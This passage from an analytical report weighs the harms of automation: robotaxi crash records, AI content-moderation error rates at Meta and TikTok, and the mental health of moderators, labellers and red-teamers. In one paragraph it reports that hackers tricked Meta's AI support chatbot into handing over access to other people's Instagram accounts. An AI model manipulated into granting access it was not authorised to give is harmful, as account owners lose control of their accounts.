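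Cruise also left the dragging out of its early statements to journalists, which described the first collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the department learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, found that employees had tried to play the full video to officials over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive them.

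California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. That year it also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, for which it paid another $500,000. Outside studies, including the one by IIHS, rely on such reports. A researcher who read only Cruise's first report would have counted the crash but missed the worst part of the injury and the software error that caused it.

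### Empty miles and extra trips

Robotaxis increase the total distance driven when they travel empty between passengers, carry people who would otherwise have taken a bus or walked, or make trips that would not otherwise have happened.

In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars had nobody inside. If empty and occupied cars are about equally likely to crash per mile, roughly half the miles were empty, though with so few crashes the share could be anywhere from about 35% to 60%.

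Human-driven ride-hailing services such as Uber are the closest precedent for the remaining costs. In 2019, Alejandro Henao and Wesley Marshall analysed trips that Henao had driven for Uber and Lyft around Denver. About 41% of the miles had no passenger. Henao and Marshall used passengers' answers about how they would otherwise have travelled to estimate that ride-hailing had increased driving by about 84%. The transport consultant Bruce Schaller estimated in 2018 that in large American cities the services added 2.8 miles of driving for every mile of personal driving they removed. In a survey that Regina Clewlow and Gouri Mishra published in 2017, between 49% and 61% of ride-hailing trips would otherwise have been made on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, or not made at all.

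The table applies the break-even rule to these estimates. Waymo's limits are 5.6 miles driven per mile replaced for injury crashes and 3.1 for police-reportable crashes. The last row assumes, pessimistically, that half of a robotaxi's miles are empty and that half of its passengers would not otherwise have gone by car.

| Source of the estimate | Miles driven per mile replaced | Change in injury crashes (82% lower rate) | Change in police-reportable crashes (68% lower rate) |
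|---|---|---|---|
| Denver ride-hailing | 1.8 | 67% fewer | 41% fewer |
| Large-city ride-hailing | 2.8 | 50% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Pessimistic case | 4.0 | 28% fewer | 28% more |

Even in the pessimistic case, injury crashes fall, although total crashes rise. That case is probably too harsh for now, because many robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber, which also drives empty between rides. It also makes robotaxis look worse by ignoring the harm that people might have suffered on foot or on a bus.

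Travel might grow more if people owned driverless cars. In a 2018 experiment, Mustapha Harb and colleagues simulated this by giving 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for a week, and the miles their cars travelled rose by 83%. Some of the increase came from errands the chauffeur ran alone. The sample was tiny and a free week probably encouraged people to experiment, but even an 83% increase in miles is far too small to cancel an 82% reduction in injury crashes.

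The evidence is mixed on whether ride-hailing made roads safer. John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi found that its arrival in cities increased fatal crashes by about 3%, which they attribute largely to more driving. Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis, who had Uber's own data on where people used the service, found that it reduced traffic deaths by about 4%, mainly by keeping drunk people from driving. Robotaxis should do better than ride-hailing whichever finding is right, because they could also keep drunk people from driving while crashing less often per mile.

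Extra miles also delay other people. San Francisco's transportation authority attributed about half of the growth in the city's congestion between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing. Robotaxis could increase congestion in the same way, however safely they drive, and Claims Journal has reported plans for Waymo to expand its fleet to 20,000. These delays are a real harm, but adding them to injuries requires a judgement about how much lost time is as bad as a given injury.

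### Displaced drivers and remote assistants

When a robotaxi takes a fare from a human driver, the driver loses income. Part of that loss is a gain to others, such as passengers who pay less or the company's shareholders, so it shouldn't go into the same total as crash injuries. The loss still matters to drivers, and nothing ensures that those who gain will compensate them.

Losing a job can also damage health. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) found that long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs died at rates 50 to 100% higher than expected in the following year. Those men had lost stable, well-paid jobs, so the figures can't simply be applied to someone who drives for Uber a few evenings a week. A full-time taxi driver who is still paying off a loan for the car or permit may be closer to their position. But taxi drivers face a high risk of robbery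 and murder as well as crashes, so a driver who finds safer work could end up better off.

Remote assistants have taken over a small part of the driver's job. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines. Because remote assistants sit in offices, traffic doesn't endanger them, and their risks are more likely to be stress and blame. In the January school bus case, the car had stopped correctly and drove on only after a person in another state answered a question wrongly. That assistant could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame even though Waymo designed the question and decided how much the car would rely on the answer.

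## Platform records after AI replaced content reviewers

Police and insurers count car crashes for their own purposes, but social media platforms keep nearly all the records of their own moderation mistakes. Some of this information is public because the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish moderation figures and lets users challenge decisions. More came out in 2026 through court filings, letters to the US Senate and interviews with Meta staff.

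### From upload to appeal

TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023* describes how the company moderates posts. Software checks each upload while only the uploader can see it. It compares the upload with known violating material, looks for objects such as extremist emblems, and searches the text and audio for keywords. It removes the clearest violations and sends doubtful cases to human moderators. Moderators also check videos that become popular or that users report, and they may decide appeals.

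Content moderation has four steps: detection, automatic action, human review and appeal. Software has long done most of the detection, and on TikTok it now makes most of the removals. According to TikTok (2024), automation removed 80% of violating videos, up from 62% a year earlier. Social Media Today (2026) reports that automation made 94.1% of TikTok's EU removals without human review in the first half of 2026. TikTok now has 3,738 moderators covering the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

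Meta is also automating human review. In March 2026 it said it would introduce its newer systems over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, describes a *Financial Times* report that large language models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some violation categories by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, takes the same report to mean 90% of all content review, a much bigger change.

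### Meta's accuracy claim

In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré, Meta says that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations, on average, in its "latest tests". Meta didn't say how many posts it tested, how often the reviewers were wrong, or who decided which answers were right. It also didn't say whether the reviewers had enough time and context to judge difficult posts.

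An average can hide large differences between types of content. In March Meta reported that its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Suppose human reviewers make equally many mistakes in two categories. If AI cuts mistakes by 60% in one and increases them by 34% in the other, total mistakes fall by 13%.

It is also unclear whether the 13% refers to mistakes per decision or to total mistakes. If it is per decision, the break-even rule gives a limit of 1/0.87, or about 1.15, so total mistakes rise once the number of decisions grows by more than about 15%. In this invented example, human reviewers get 5% of a million monthly decisions wrong:

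| | Decisions per month | Share wrong | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 |
| AI, same volume | 1,000,000 | 4.35% | 43,500 |
| AI, 15% more decisions | 1,150,000 | 4.35% | 50,000 |
| AI, 50% more decisions | 1,500,000 | 4.35% | 65,300 |

Growth like this is plausible because Meta says the systems can add capacity in any language as needed. The extra decisions would catch violations that nobody had time to review before, so they could be worthwhile even if total mistakes rose.

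The benefit of finding 10% more violations depends on how many the reviewers were already finding. If they found 50 of every 100, the AI finds 55, and the number missed falls from 50 to 45. If they found 90, the AI finds 99, and the number missed falls from 10 to 1.

The two kinds of error also hurt different people. A wrongful removal harms the person who posted, while a missed violation harms people who appear in the content, are targeted by it or see it. Platforms can usually reduce one kind of error by changing how strong a suspicion they require before acting, but this increases the other kind. If Meta's claim holds in everyday use for both kinds, both groups suffer less harm at the same volume of content, and the company has done more than shift harm from one group to the other.

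### Banned users and automated appeals

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged their Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, accusing them of fraud and deception. A week later it rejected their appeal and told them they couldn't request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises this and other cases from the *New York Times*.

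After hackers took over Athenia Rodney's accounts, Meta banned them over alleged child-exploitation material. Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, sent Meta identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but she got the accounts back only after a newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

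Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts the *Times* asked about. If that is true, these bans aren't evidence against the newer models. They do show that the harm from a mistaken ban depends on how quickly an appeal reverses it, ranging from annoyance if the ban lasts a day to the loss of a business if it is permanent. Suppose the new systems make 13% fewer wrongful bans, but automated appeals lengthen the average wrongful lockout from one week to three. Users would then be locked out for 2.6 times as many days in total.

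Meta's promise to keep people involved in appeals over disabled accounts doesn't guarantee that a person will read each one. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) allows automated moderation but calls for qualified staff to ensure that platforms handle complaints fairly, according to *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*. The Commission has also made a preliminary finding that Meta's system for challenging decisions breaches the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

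Automated customer support has failed in a different way. In May, hackers tricked Meta's AI support chatbot into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts, about 20,000 according to Hutchinson and 34,000 according to Constantin. Con artists fool human support staff too, but the same trick worked on the chatbot for anyone who knew it.

### Political accounts in autumn 2026

Some of the most prominent mistakes came during election campaigns. On October 10, President Lula's re-election campaign complained to Brazil's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also cited comments calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner, which Meta's automatic translation had changed to "future president".

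Meta denied treating the candidates differently and blamed technical errors. According to Wallace, prosecutors answered that the errors varied by candidate, which they thought undermined this explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. Lula won on October 25 with 51.8% of valid votes, and nobody has shown how many votes the restrictions affected, if any.

A week before that vote, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually frequent posting. The next day it said its security software had detected an AI tool reading profiles in rapid bursts and had wrongly taken the account down. Meta also blamed automation for removing the page of a US Senate candidate in Florida. The No Kings error came from software that looks for suspicious activity,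 so it is weak evidence of how well Meta's language models judge posts.

In a count of errors, the No Kings suspension would be one mistake that Meta soon corrected, but it came at the worst time of the day for the organisers. Meta told the Brazilian court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. The Hansons had no such guarantee. If human review becomes scarce and platforms reserve it for well-known users, ordinary users will bear more of the harm from the remaining errors.

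The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month. Takedowns may have increased, but people may also have become more likely to report them to the group. The count also doesn't separate wrongful removals from justified ones.

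### Smaller languages and content left up

Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the company's AI struggles with nuance, especially outside English. Both this and Meta's claim about how many languages its systems cover can be true, since a system can process a language and still misread its jokes and slurs.

The DSA requires large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated systems for each official EU language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in the EU's standard format, which cover the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, but X gave them for only seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

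Figures by country can hide the problem. Those for Romania, for example, combine posts in Romanian with posts by the Hungarian-speaking minority. Platforms don't have to report figures for languages that aren't official in the EU, such as Arabic and Swahili. The public database of individual moderation decisions can't fill the gap either, because, as *Trading nuance for scale* points out, the DSA doesn't require platforms to record the language of the content they moderate.

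Missed violations are even harder to count, because content that stays up often leaves no record of a decision. Harrison Dupré writes in *Futurism* that Meta failed to remove AI-generated videos showing physical child abuse and the sexual abuse of girls, even after users reported them. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the DSA, has more systematic evidence. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it overturned 70% of the platform decisions it examined that had left reported hate speech up. The figure was 83% for TikTok and 58% for YouTube, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*.

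Those percentages don't show how often platforms wrongly leave hate speech up, since people are more likely to take a dispute to an outside body if they expect to win. The Centre also rules for the user when a platform doesn't send it the content, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. The figures don't separate decisions made by software from those made by people, so they can't show whether AI has made the problem worse.

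### Child-abuse reports that police couldn't use

American law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes reports to police. If software files reports that nobody at the company has checked, NCMEC and the police have to sort them.

The clearest example is Amazon's AI division, which sent about 1.1 million reports of suspected child abuse material in 2025. Police could use none of them because Amazon included no information about a suspect or location, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Amazon staff later reviewed the reports and found that 99.6% were false positives, confirming 4,376 cases of abuse material. The committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child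 Safety Results* (2026) says Amazon has since withdrawn the false reports and now has people check what its software finds on the public web before reporting it. This spares police that work, but human reviewers again have to view some of the material and risk being injured by it.

Meta filed nearly 11 million reports with NCMEC in 2025. In a March 16, 2026 letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, NCMEC described quality problems in nearly 1.2 million of them, all about online enticement or child sex trafficking. Police couldn't pursue many of these. NCMEC also complained of duplicate reports, violent content unrelated to child exploitation, and false positives from software meant to detect users lying about their age. It said Meta had failed on 11 occasions to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts.

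In its May 19 reply to Grassley, Meta (2026) acknowledged that expanding automatic scanning on Instagram had temporarily produced a large number of duplicates in mid-2025. It attributed the violent content to a fault in how its systems bundled files, and said it had fixed both problems. On suicide, Meta said NCMEC had asked it to focus on the most urgent cases.

When Meta's age-detection software estimated that someone who claimed to be an adult was probably a child, Meta reported the conversation as possible exploitation. Investigators told Meta that these reports didn't explain the estimate well enough for them to get a judge's permission to request records. A child might get no help as a result, and police could also end up investigating a conversation between two adults if the software was wrong. Meta has since added more of the conversation to such reports and labels those that rest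 on the software's estimate alone.

AI was only partly responsible for the growth in reports. The REPORT Act of 2024 for the first time required technology companies to report the online enticement of children (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Meta says this is partly why its enticement reports surged from 2024. Meta and NCMEC then created a category for less serious sexual messages so that NCMEC could keep them from going straight to police task forces. Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them there anyway. According to Meta, fixing the error cut reports reaching the task forces by about 45%, not counting reports of abuse images and videos.

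Too many reports can hurt children even when detection improves. Suppose police receive 1,000 reports, of which 100 concern a child in danger, and have time to investigate 500 chosen at random. They reach about 50 of those children. A new system finds 150 children in danger but sends 3,000 reports. If police still investigate 500 at random, they reach only about 25 children. Labels that help officers pick out urgent cases could reverse that result, so poor information in a report can matter as much as a false alarm.

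The automated reports also have large benefits. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta sent more than two million reports of abuse images and videos, far more than people could find by hand. By August 2026, NCMEC had told Grassley that all eight companies in the inquiry had significantly improved their reporting. The reports did harm investigators, but companies and NCMEC could reduce much of that harm once somebody recorded what was wrong with them.

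### What European error rates measure

The standardised EU reports include three measures of automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, and recall is the share of all violations that the software catches. Subtracting precision from 100% gives the share of flags that were wrong, and subtracting recall gives the share of violations missed. The table uses the platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025, compiled by Trujillo and colleagues.

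| | Flagged items that broke no rule | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| Snapchat | 6% | 5% |
| Instagram | 3% | 27% |
| Facebook | 4% | 48% |
| X | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 13.7% | 99.85% |

Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% after rounding, although its software missed almost half of all violations. This is possible because most posts are harmless. If 1,000 of a million posts broke the rules, software with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22. It would classify about 99.95% of the posts correctly.

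The table is a poor guide to which platform moderates best because the companies have different rules and choose their own ways of testing. YouTube's figure probably reflects an unusual method of calculation, since its software surely doesn't miss nearly every violation. People may also catch some of what the software misses.

These figures also can't show whether AI does better than people. The DSA requires platforms to report the error rate of their automated systems, but the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists no matching requirement for human reviewers. The individual records don't help much, because platforms label them inconsistently. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked almost all its decisions as non-automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no decision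 as fully automated. Moderation therefore has no human benchmark like the one for driving, and outsiders can't check Meta's comparison against public data.

Automated moderation with a low error rate can still remove many items wrongly. TikTok took down about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025. Automation handled 93.8% of them, and TikTok confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions as correct, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026). The other 2.4% amounts to about 2.5 million wrongful removals.

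TikTok reported 27.8 million removals and 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025 in its *Digital Services Act* (2025). By its later report, removals had apparently quadrupled and the error rate had tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%. But TikTok also began counting comments and using the EU's standard format between the two reports, so we can't tell how much its moderation changed.

### Why reversals understate mistakes

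Platforms have often estimated error rates from appeals, and the result depends on the denominator. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report September 2023* puts the error rate of its automated moderation at about 6%, which is the share of appealed videos and ads that TikTok restored. For the following quarter, TikTok instead calculated the share of original decisions that it overturned, which was 1.4%.

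Snap's *Den Europæiske Union* (2026), the company's EU transparency page, has enough data to calculate reversals as a share of appeals and as a share of all enforcement actions. In 2025, Snapchat's scans led to 61,774 enforcement actions against EU users over child-abuse images. Users appealed 12,246 of these, and Snap reversed 1,012, which is 8.3% of appeals but only 1.6% of all actions. The lower figure is the error rate only if the 49,528 actions that nobody appealed were all correct. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there were about 5,100 mistakes rather than 1,012. The true number is probably in between, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

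Across all platforms in the EU, users have appealed 165 million decisions since the DSA took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This total includes decisions by people as well as software. Outside bodies overturned 52% of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed in the first half of 2025, but there were only about 1,800 of these disputes, and they were unusual cases.

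Reversals are more useful as a minimum count of wrong removals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows how successful appeals can reveal that a platform has missed its own accuracy target. In its example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 of a million removals. At least 4.7% were therefore wrong, regardless of who appealed. The platform could dispute that it missed its target only by showing that more than 36% of the reversals weren't real corrections, for example because it had restored posts as a favour.

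TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Reinstatements equaled 4.8% of removals, twice the error rate TikTok reported for automated moderation in the EU. The two rates don't contradict each other, because the worldwide figure includes removals by people and TikTok may have removed some of the reinstated videos in an earlier quarter. The difference is still a good reason to ask TikTok for figures that cover the same videos.

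A minimum can also be far below the true error rate. Many people don't appeal, and some who do are wrongly turned down. Agarwal and colleagues note that the original system, the appeal and the company's audit may all rely on the same misreading of a rule. The resulting mistakes can then go undetected and be left out of the error rate.

Automating appeals can make a platform look more accurate. Suppose human reviewers grant 30% of appeals and the software that replaces them grants 10%. If users appeal as often as before, reversals fall by two-thirds, even if the platform wrongly removes just as many posts.

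## Health studies and testimony from moderators and data labellers

Platforms publish how many posts they remove by mistake, but not how many of their moderators fall ill. Researchers' and doctors' estimates of the share of moderators with trauma range from 5% to 80%. Much of this variation comes from differences in whom they examined and how they defined illness.

### How common trauma symptoms are

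Many studies look for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which someone keeps reliving a terrible event through nightmares or unwanted memories, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge. Since 2013 the American psychiatric manual has allowed the diagnosis for people who repeatedly see such events on a screen at work.

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators in countries such as India and the Philippines, recruiting them by email through contractors of a major technology company. These moderators spent about three hours a day on potentially distressing material. On questionnaires, 26% scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD and 48% above the one for depression. (A higher PTSD figure in the paper, 48%, covers only the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma.)

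The team also compared 19 moderators around Seattle with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who didn't expect to see disturbing content. Trained interviewers assessed everyone in both groups.

| | Moderators | Labellers and support staff |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| PTSD, by interview | 5% | 0% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 16% | 0% |
| Past major depression, by interview | 58% | 27% |
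| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 11% | 38% |

Five of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire's cutoff for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. If the same ratio held overseas, the rate there would be about 5% instead of 26%, although a ratio based on five people could easily be far off. The questionnaire also picks up symptoms from any past trauma, which may be why some of the comparison group scored above the cutoff.

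The moderators were still in worse mental health than the comparison group on most measures. But nobody had tested them before they took the job, so some of the past depression may have started earlier. Microsoft funded the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) had better recruitment. It surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company in the entertainment industry and found that 24% had moderate to severe distress on a ten-question scale. An earlier anonymous online survey, open to any moderator, had found 35%. The gap may be partly because people in distress are more likely to answer an open survey, though the two groups also differed in age, sex and region. For comparison, an older study found that 17% of students scored in the same range.

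Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.7 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than once a month. This supports the idea that cutting exposure would help, but moderators judged for themselves what was distressing, and people who are already unwell may find more content distressing. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and daily hours of exposure. Most of their participants viewed such material for about four hours a day or less, so exposure varied little.

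The harm also depends on the job a moderator would otherwise have. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, half of the 89 people who had moved into moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

These surveys cover people still in the job and miss anyone who became ill and left. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, tried to follow the same people over time. The researchers work for TaskUs, an outsourcing company that screens applicants for resilience and gives its moderators special training. Among 311 moderators, symptoms of trauma from other people's suffering barely changed between the first months in the job and roughly a year in.

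Only 131 people had data for the last survey, though. Based on the published averages, the missing 180 had averaged about 22.3 on the trauma scale at the previous survey, compared with 20.4 for those who remained. Some had started work too late to take the last survey, but others may have left because of the job. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the training protected anyone.

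### The diagnoses in the Kenyan lawsuit

The highest PTSD rate comes from a lawsuit in Nairobi against Meta and its contractor Sama, brought by people who moderated Facebook posts between 2019 and 2023. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 volunteers from the 185 claimants. He classed 81% of them as having severe PTSD, according to Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*. The symptoms had lasted at least a year after the moderators left the job, and at least 40 people were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication, according to Odongo (2026), in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*.

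About 117 people, or 81% of the claimants assessed, had severe PTSD, which is a terrible record for one office. But 81% isn't the rate for Facebook moderators in general, because people who sue over an injury are more likely to be injured than their colleagues. If none of the 41 claimants who weren't assessed had severe PTSD, the rate among claimants would be 63%. If all the claimants were among the 260 moderators whom Sama laid off in 2023, and only these 117 had severe PTSD, the rate among the 260 would be 45%. More than 260 people may have worked there over four years, which would lower the rate further.

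Claimants also stand to gain money from a diagnosis, and Kanyanya examined them for a court case. But a doctor's assessment is better evidence than a questionnaire alone, and he concluded that their work was the main cause of their condition.

Causes other than the work probably contributed to the harm in some cases. Dinika's *The Human Cost Of Our AI-Driven Future* tells the story of Abrha, who fled the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Sama recruited him for his languages and had him moderate posts from the same war, and in one of them he saw his cousin's body. The war had harmed him before he had to watch more of it at work.

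Meta declined to discuss the medical reports. It said it sets expectations about counselling and training in its contracts, and that moderators can blur graphic images or view them in black and white. RMIT notes that a recent Australian study cast doubt on how well those features work.

### Whether moderators now see less

Automation seems to have reduced the amount of graphic material TikTok's staff handle. A TikTok representative told Bloomberg that moderators removed 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos as software took over more of the removals, according to The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*. But this figure leaves out the videos moderators watched and decided to keep, and it doesn't measure the hours they spent watching.

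The company's removal totals support the same conclusion. TikTok removed nearly 62 million videos in the first quarter of 2021, according to Deseret News, shortly before it expanded automatic removal. In the last quarter of 2025 it removed 175.3 million, of which software removed 152.6 million and people about 22.7 million. Although the total has nearly tripled, people now remove fewer videos than in early 2021, unless software was already making almost two-thirds of the removals then.

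More recently, growth in total removals has offset part of the fall in removals by people. TikTok told a British parliamentary committee that it removed 153.1 million videos in the last quarter of 2024. If software made 80% of those removals, the share TikTok reported in 2024, then removals by people fell by about 26% over the following year. They would have fallen by 35% if the total had stayed the same.

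Total exposure can fall while each moderator's exposure rises. TikTok's moderation staff for the EU shrank by 41% between October 2024 and the first half of 2026. If human removals fall by 26% while staff fall by 41%, the number of removals per remaining moderator rises by about a quarter. Moderators who stay would then be worse off, even though the people who no longer do the job would benefit.

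RMIT reports that Meta took down more than 20 million violent and graphic posts in the second quarter of 2025, and caught 97% of them before they reached users. The other 3% is about 600,000 posts. The 97% figure doesn't measure how many posts a person had to look at, because software can find a post and then send it to a reviewer.

Some of the exposure has moved to other countries. After Meta's moderation hub in Nairobi closed in 2023, Meta's contractors set up another in Accra, Ghana, where about 150 people work, according to eNCA's *Lawyers probe 'dire' conditions for Meta content moderators in Ghana*. Moderators there have reported depression, insomnia and substance abuse, and one told the *Guardian* that the work had driven him to attempt suicide. Lawyers who visited told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that the conditions were the worst they had seen in six years of working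 with moderators. The contractor, Teleperformance, replied that it offers a wellbeing programme and base pay more than double the minimum wage.

AI didn't cause that move, but the move shows why a fall in one country's moderation staff is poor evidence that exposure has fallen. When TikTok put more than 400 London jobs at risk in 2025, it said it was investing in AI and concentrating the work in fewer places. According to Radio Royal, Sky News understood that agency workers abroad would replace some of the London moderators. Those replacements would transfer the risk to other people instead of removing it.

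### Harder cases and AI tools that need correcting

TikTok told Bloomberg that its human moderators now concentrate on rarer tasks that need more context, because software takes the clearest cases. The posts left to moderators aren't necessarily more gruesome, since software recognises a clear beheading video more easily than coded hate speech. A moderator may see less graphic violence but spend the whole day on difficult judgements.

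Of the 13 moderators Bloomberg interviewed in 2025, 12 said their AI tools made the job harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said the tool's suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time, so her team ignored them. A TikTok moderator using the name Kevin said the failure rate was up to 70%. In one video, the software flagged a car's low fuel gauge when the problem was a speedometer reading of 200 kilometres an hour.

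Kevin also had to correct these mistakes. For a video of a fight, moderators answered questions about whether a hand came down at a certain speed, whether the victim seemed badly hurt and whether there was blood. Someone who only has to decide whether to remove the video could stop much sooner. Kevin believes the answers train the software that will replace him, although his employer hasn't told him so.

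Wrongful removals by the software also create more work for moderators. Michael Nkoko, who moderated for a Meta contractor, said that appeals against the software's mistakes added to his workload while his daily quota stayed the same. Many of the appealed posts are harmless, so they mainly add pressure rather than trauma. But pressure matters, because Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators under more stress, and those who thought worse of their workplace culture, had more symptoms of depression.

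Thirteen people can't represent a global workforce, and moderators who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to criticise it. Newer models may also make fewer of these mistakes. The interviews are still good evidence that a company can introduce AI to help moderators and end up giving them more work.

Faster quotas are a separate problem. In the Kenyan court documents that Odongo describes, workers say that Sama cut the time for each post from 70 seconds to 50. Over six hours of reviewing, that raises the number of posts a worker sees from 309 to 432. The documents don't link the cut to AI, so automation may not have caused it.

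### People who label examples and test chatbots

People who label training examples may have to watch the same videos and read the same texts as moderators, though most labelling is harmless. Gauthier and colleagues interviewed 26 labellers and support workers, none of whom had PTSD.

In the best-known case of harmful labelling, a 2023 *Time* investigation found that contractors in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling some of the most extreme material used to train an early model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI used such labels to build filters that protect ChatGPT's users.

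Workers also move between the two jobs. Kings, another former Sama worker whom Dinika interviewed, began by labelling training data and accepted a promotion to moderator for slightly more money. He then spent his days reviewing videos of child sexual abuse. He says the images made intimacy with his wife impossible and that she left him. He describes the company's counselling as grossly inadequate. Meta told Dinika that it requires contractors to provide 24-hour on-site support and access to private healthcare.

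Protection seems to be worst where pay is lowest. According to the court documents, moderators in Kenya earned about $2.20 an hour and had medical cover worth around $390, while those in other countries earned $18 to $20 an hour. More than half of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year.

Red-teaming is a newer kind of work in which people try to make chatbots produce harmful output so that developers can prevent it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that red-teamers have to think of the abuse themselves, whereas moderators review what other people have posted. They coax the model into producing something disturbing, record how harmful it is, and start again. An AI trainer for Meta described spending "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile", according to RMIT.

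There is much less health research on red-teamers than on moderators. Gauthier and colleagues think the risks could be similar, but they didn't study any red-teamers. Inventing an abuser's words could be worse than reading them, or having control over the conversation could make the work easier.

Some supposed AI products also have people doing the work directly. Dinika writes that Facebook's "AI-powered" assistant M relied more on people than on software. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan data worker, has described being paid to play invented romantic partners in online chats, and suspecting that his messages were also training AI companions. If a person writes a companion's messages, the human role remains. The user may be unknowingly confiding in a stranger who has to fake affection for a living. Asia's account shows that such work exists, but not how common it is or whether any well-known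 companion app depends on it.

### Comparing hours of exposure

Labelling can greatly reduce exposure because one labelled example can help a filter catch many similar posts. In a hypothetical example, three people each label the same million violent videos, spending 50 seconds on each, which takes about 42,000 hours in total. Over a quarter, the resulting filter spares moderators 20 million viewings of the same length, roughly the number of violent or graphic posts that Meta removed in one quarter. That saves about 278,000 hours, so the filter saves as much time in about two weeks as the labelling took.

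The saving would be smaller if labellers had to answer detailed questions about each video, or if the company needed new labels every month. An hour of labelling may also do more damage than an hour of moderation if the labeller has no counselling or sick pay. But in this example, an hour of labelling would have to do nearly seven times as much damage to cancel the first quarter's saving.

The bigger uncertainty is what would have happened without the filter. Meta might never have hired enough people to watch 20 million violent posts, and many of those posts would have stayed up. In that case the filter mostly protects users, and labelling exposes workers to more violence. Thousands of people who would have glimpsed a video and scrolled past no longer see it, while three labellers have to watch it closely. That may well be a good trade, but it moves some of the harm from users to workers.

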